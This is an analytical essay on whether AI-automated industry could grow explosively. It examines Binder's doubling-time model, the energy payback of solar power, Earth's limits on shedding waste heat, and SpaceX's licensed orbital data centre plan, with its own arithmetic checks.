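Today, every new power station needs people to mine the metals, make the parts and put them together. If AI could control robots well enough to do all of this work, the robots could build power stations, as well as factories that make more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages and estimates how fast growth could be in each. In the first, AI directs human workers, and this better direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots take over the physical work, and robot factories using today's technology could copy themselves about once a year. In the third, very small machines build things faster than large ones can, and the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks.

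*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) tests the middle stage against American industrial data. Government tables for 2017 record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Other tables record the machines and buildings each industry owns. Binder uses these tables to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if robots replaced all workers and the economy used its output to expand. To illustrate, if a set of factories could build new factories worth 60 per cent of its own value each year, after replacing whatever wore out, it would double in a little over a year.

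The actual calculation gives a similar answer. After allowing for the cost of robots and computers, more expensive minerals and fuel, and construction delays, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance. If they never stopped, the doubling time would be about nine months. An economy that put only half its output into growth would double every 20 months, according to Binder. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

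Energy slows this growth but does not stop it. Expanding the economy fourfold would largely exhaust the world's oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. Before accounting for construction delays, the series gives doubling times of about 0.9 years with fossil fuels at present costs, 1.4 with nuclear power and 1.5 with solar panels and batteries (converted here from growth rates).

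The start would be slower still, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machines that make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AI can do all human work, and two more years to double again. Generation would then be about 14 terawatts. If it doubled every year and a half after that, by our calculation it would reach 6,000 terawatts about 20 years after full automation.

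This is good evidence that the supply of workers, rather than energy or metal, keeps industry growing slowly, but much weaker evidence that an industrial explosion will happen. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The calculation also assumes AI that can already do every job, so it doesn't help developers who are waiting for turbines today.

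The calculation also leaves out permission to build. Texas stopped connecting large data centres although it had land and fuel, and a robot that could build a substation in a week would still have had to wait. Binder replies that some government would allow the robots, because doing so would make its country or state much richer than its neighbours. That seems plausible over decades, but it wouldn't necessarily help a developer whose own government had refused.

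### The energy a solar panel must repay

A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself until its panels have produced enough energy to make the next set. A panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days.

Payback time limits growth in a simple way. Suppose a society uses all its solar energy to make more panels, and the payback time is $\tau$. Panels that supply $P$ watts can then add at most $P/\tau$ watts of new supply per unit of time, so

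$$\text{growth rate} \le \frac{1}{\tau}, \qquad \text{doubling time} \ge 0.69\,\tau$$

Unlike Chaisson's curve, Binder's model of an American economy that runs on solar power gives an energy limit on the speed of growth. In the model, electricity has a payback time of 1.6 years, the longest of any industry, so its supply can't double in less than about 1.1 years. The equivalent figure for steel is under three weeks.

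However, other industries would soon limit growth instead. In a version of the model with today's mix of fuels and no construction delays, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that making energy free would cut the economy's shortest doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half (own conversion). Machine tools and steel would then be the limit.

Better panels would raise the limit. Most of the material in a modern panel is there to survive 25 years outdoors, and a rapidly growing economy wouldn't need its panels to last that long. Binder therefore designed a thin plastic film that robots could unroll across the ground and replace after a year. With iron batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. The shortest possible doubling time, including the factories that make the system and the delays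 between steps, ranges from 9 to 23 days across the four versions he considered.

Nobody has built such a system. Binder used AI models to help design it and to estimate the size of its factories. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. He also warns that robots and chips have longer supply chains, which might slow growth more than energy does. The result is better read as showing that physics allows payback times far below a year than as a prediction of doubling in weeks.

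The design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, and of tin at about 1,000 terawatts. Seawater contains more iodine, and other designs could probably do without caesium.

In *Energy and Growth*, the economist Lemoine (2025) finds that growth fails if the energy gained for each unit of energy invested can't stay above a threshold, and that only a manufactured source such as solar panels can sustain growth in the long run. A panel that lasts 25 years and repays the energy used to make it in one year returns 25 times that energy over its life. Binder's film would return about 35 times the energy used to make it in its single year (own arithmetic), so its short life wouldn't be a disadvantage.

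### Whether the Earth could shed the heat

All the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses this fact to make the strongest claim of any about a long-run energy limit. Zhu and Zhu argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades will be thermodynamics and the Earth's limited capacity for heat, rather than data or capital. They add that the climate could change abruptly once heating passes some critical point.

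They never estimate where that point is, but one watt per square metre of the Earth's surface is a useful test. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds nearly four watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by roughly 3 °C, so one extra watt would warm it by about 0.8 °C (own arithmetic). Human energy use now releases about 0.04 watts per square metre. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* also says that this heat causes much less warming than greenhouse gases do.

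As the first table shows, data centres would release one watt of heat per square metre after 13 years if their energy use doubled every year, or after 58 years if it grew by 17 per cent a year. Those dates count only the electricity, but a nuclear plant releases about three joules of heat for every joule of electricity it sends out. On nuclear power, data centres would therefore reach that level a year and a half sooner with yearly doubling and seven years sooner at 17 per cent (own arithmetic). Zhu and Zhu are therefore right that heat would become a serious problem within decades if the fastest growth continued. But developers, who now struggle to connect single gigawatts, would first have to find hundreds of terawatts of power.

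A planet has no maximum rate of radiation, so their description of the Earth's outlet for heat as already working near its maximum is also misleading. As a planet warms, it radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. The limit on waste heat is how much warming people and ecosystems can bear. That limit could still be tight, and tipping points could make it tighter, but it depends on what else is warming the planet.

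The source of the energy matters even more. Zhu and Zhu accept that solar and wind power are "thermodynamically safe" because they redirect energy that the Sun has already delivered. This removes much of their argument, since solar power is the most promising source for very large growth. Solar panels can still add some heat, however, because a dark panel absorbs sunlight that bright sand would have reflected. If the sand reflects 35 per cent of the light and the panel 10 per cent, each square metre in a sunny desert adds about 50 watts of heat while supplying about 40 watts of electricity. On dark ground, the extra heat would be close to zero (own arithmetic with assumed reflectivities).

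Zhu and Zhu hope that AI will offset its own heat by reducing waste elsewhere, for example by planning better routes for ships. They would judge AI by how many joules it saves for each joule it uses. That could work well while AI's energy use is small. But even if AI eliminated all of the 20 terawatts that humanity now uses, data centres whose energy use doubled every year would cancel that saving in about three weeks of growth once they approached 510 terawatts (own arithmetic).

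In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith calculate that if energy use grew 15 per cent a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years, according to a summary in the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026). They get the number of years by dividing 10 by the growth rate, which implies that energy use grows about 22,000-fold in that time.

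The blog gives the energy that data centres use as its starting point. But 22,000 times the 47 gigawatts they used in 2024 is only about 1,000 terawatts, or two watts per square metre, which would warm the planet by a couple of degrees at most. The growth would boil water only if it started from humanity's entire 20 terawatts and all of that grew at AI's rate. Starting from data centres alone, reaching that point at the same growth rate would take more than 100 years (own arithmetic). As the blog points out, people would be unable to live on the planet long before its surface boiled.

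### Data centres in orbit

Moving computers into space would keep their heat away from the Earth and give them sunlight unblocked by clouds. On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, allowed the rocket company SpaceX to launch up to a million orbital data centres under the name Starmind. According to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, each satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts. A million would generate up to 250 gigawatts, more than four times what all data centres drew in 2025 (own arithmetic).

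SpaceX has described the system as a first step towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power" (quoted in FCC, 2026). The whole fleet would use less than a quadrillionth of that power (own arithmetic).

SpaceX has a licence but is still a long way from a working system. It has until November 2033 to put its first satellite into service. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026) lists the later deadlines as 100,000 satellites by 2035, half a million by 2038 and all of them by 2040. About 17,000 satellites of any kind are in orbit now, and operators sometimes ask for more than they plan to launch, according to HeadTopics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026), a reposted Reuters report. Satellite Today's *Space Is Coming for Silicon* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned investors that orbital AI computing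 is unproven and may never be commercially viable.

Very little AI hardware has been launched into space. According to Stewart (2026), SpaceX's competitor Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. An H100 draws less than a kilowatt. Stewart was campaigning against SpaceX's application and so had a reason to point to a rival.

Cooling a satellite is hard, even though space is cold, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. The satellite has to radiate its heat instead. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) presents radiative cooling as one of the system's advantages. In the design that New Atlas describes, liquid carries the heat to 110 square metres of double-sided radiators, which stay edge-on to the Sun.

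The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives a rough check. If $A$ is the total radiating area and $\epsilon$ describes how well the surface radiates, then

$$Q = \epsilon\,\sigma\,A\,T^4$$

where $\sigma$ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. With both sides counted and $\epsilon$ at 0.9, the radiators would shed about 140 kilowatts at 60 °C. To shed the full 250 kilowatts, they would have to run at about 113 °C (own arithmetic, ignoring heat from the Sun and the Earth). SpaceX could avoid this by running below peak power, using chips that tolerate more heat, or adding radiators, which would add weight. The US Government Accountability Office also named heat as a main challenge in April, along with collisions, IBTimes UK reports.

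Launch capacity looks like the tighter constraint. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026), an analysis by a former employee of one of the licence's opponents, uses SpaceX's filing as its main evidence. The company wants to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year and says this "will require thousands of launches per year". Regulators have so far approved or cleared about 145 launches a year for Starship, the large rocket the plan depends on, which has reached orbit twice.

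If a satellite weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt and Starship carried 100 tonnes, one launch would carry 10 megawatts. Launching 100 gigawatts would take 10,000 flights. The 145 flights would carry about 1.5 gigawatts a year, slightly more than the site in New Carlisle needs today (own arithmetic with assumed weights).

The price of a launch may matter less than the number of launches. Canales cites prices from $30 per kilogram, used by Starcloud, to $500, which its chief executive gave in March. At the assumed weight, getting a gigawatt into orbit would cost between $0.3 billion and $5 billion (own arithmetic), compared with the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt site on the ground. Both launch prices depend on Starship flying cheaply and often, which it doesn't yet do. The satellites themselves are also expensive, and their chips are hard to repair. In the four independent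 cost models that Canales reviewed, computing in orbit costs from about 1.5 times to over three times as much as on Earth.

A launch also releases heat on Earth. Zhu and Zhu say that an orbital data centre helps only if it runs long enough to offset that heat. A Starship that burned 1,000 tonnes of methane to launch 10 megawatts of computers would release as much heat as those computers produce in about two months (own arithmetic, leaving out the energy to make the satellites and fuel). A satellite that worked for several years would easily offset the heat from its launch.
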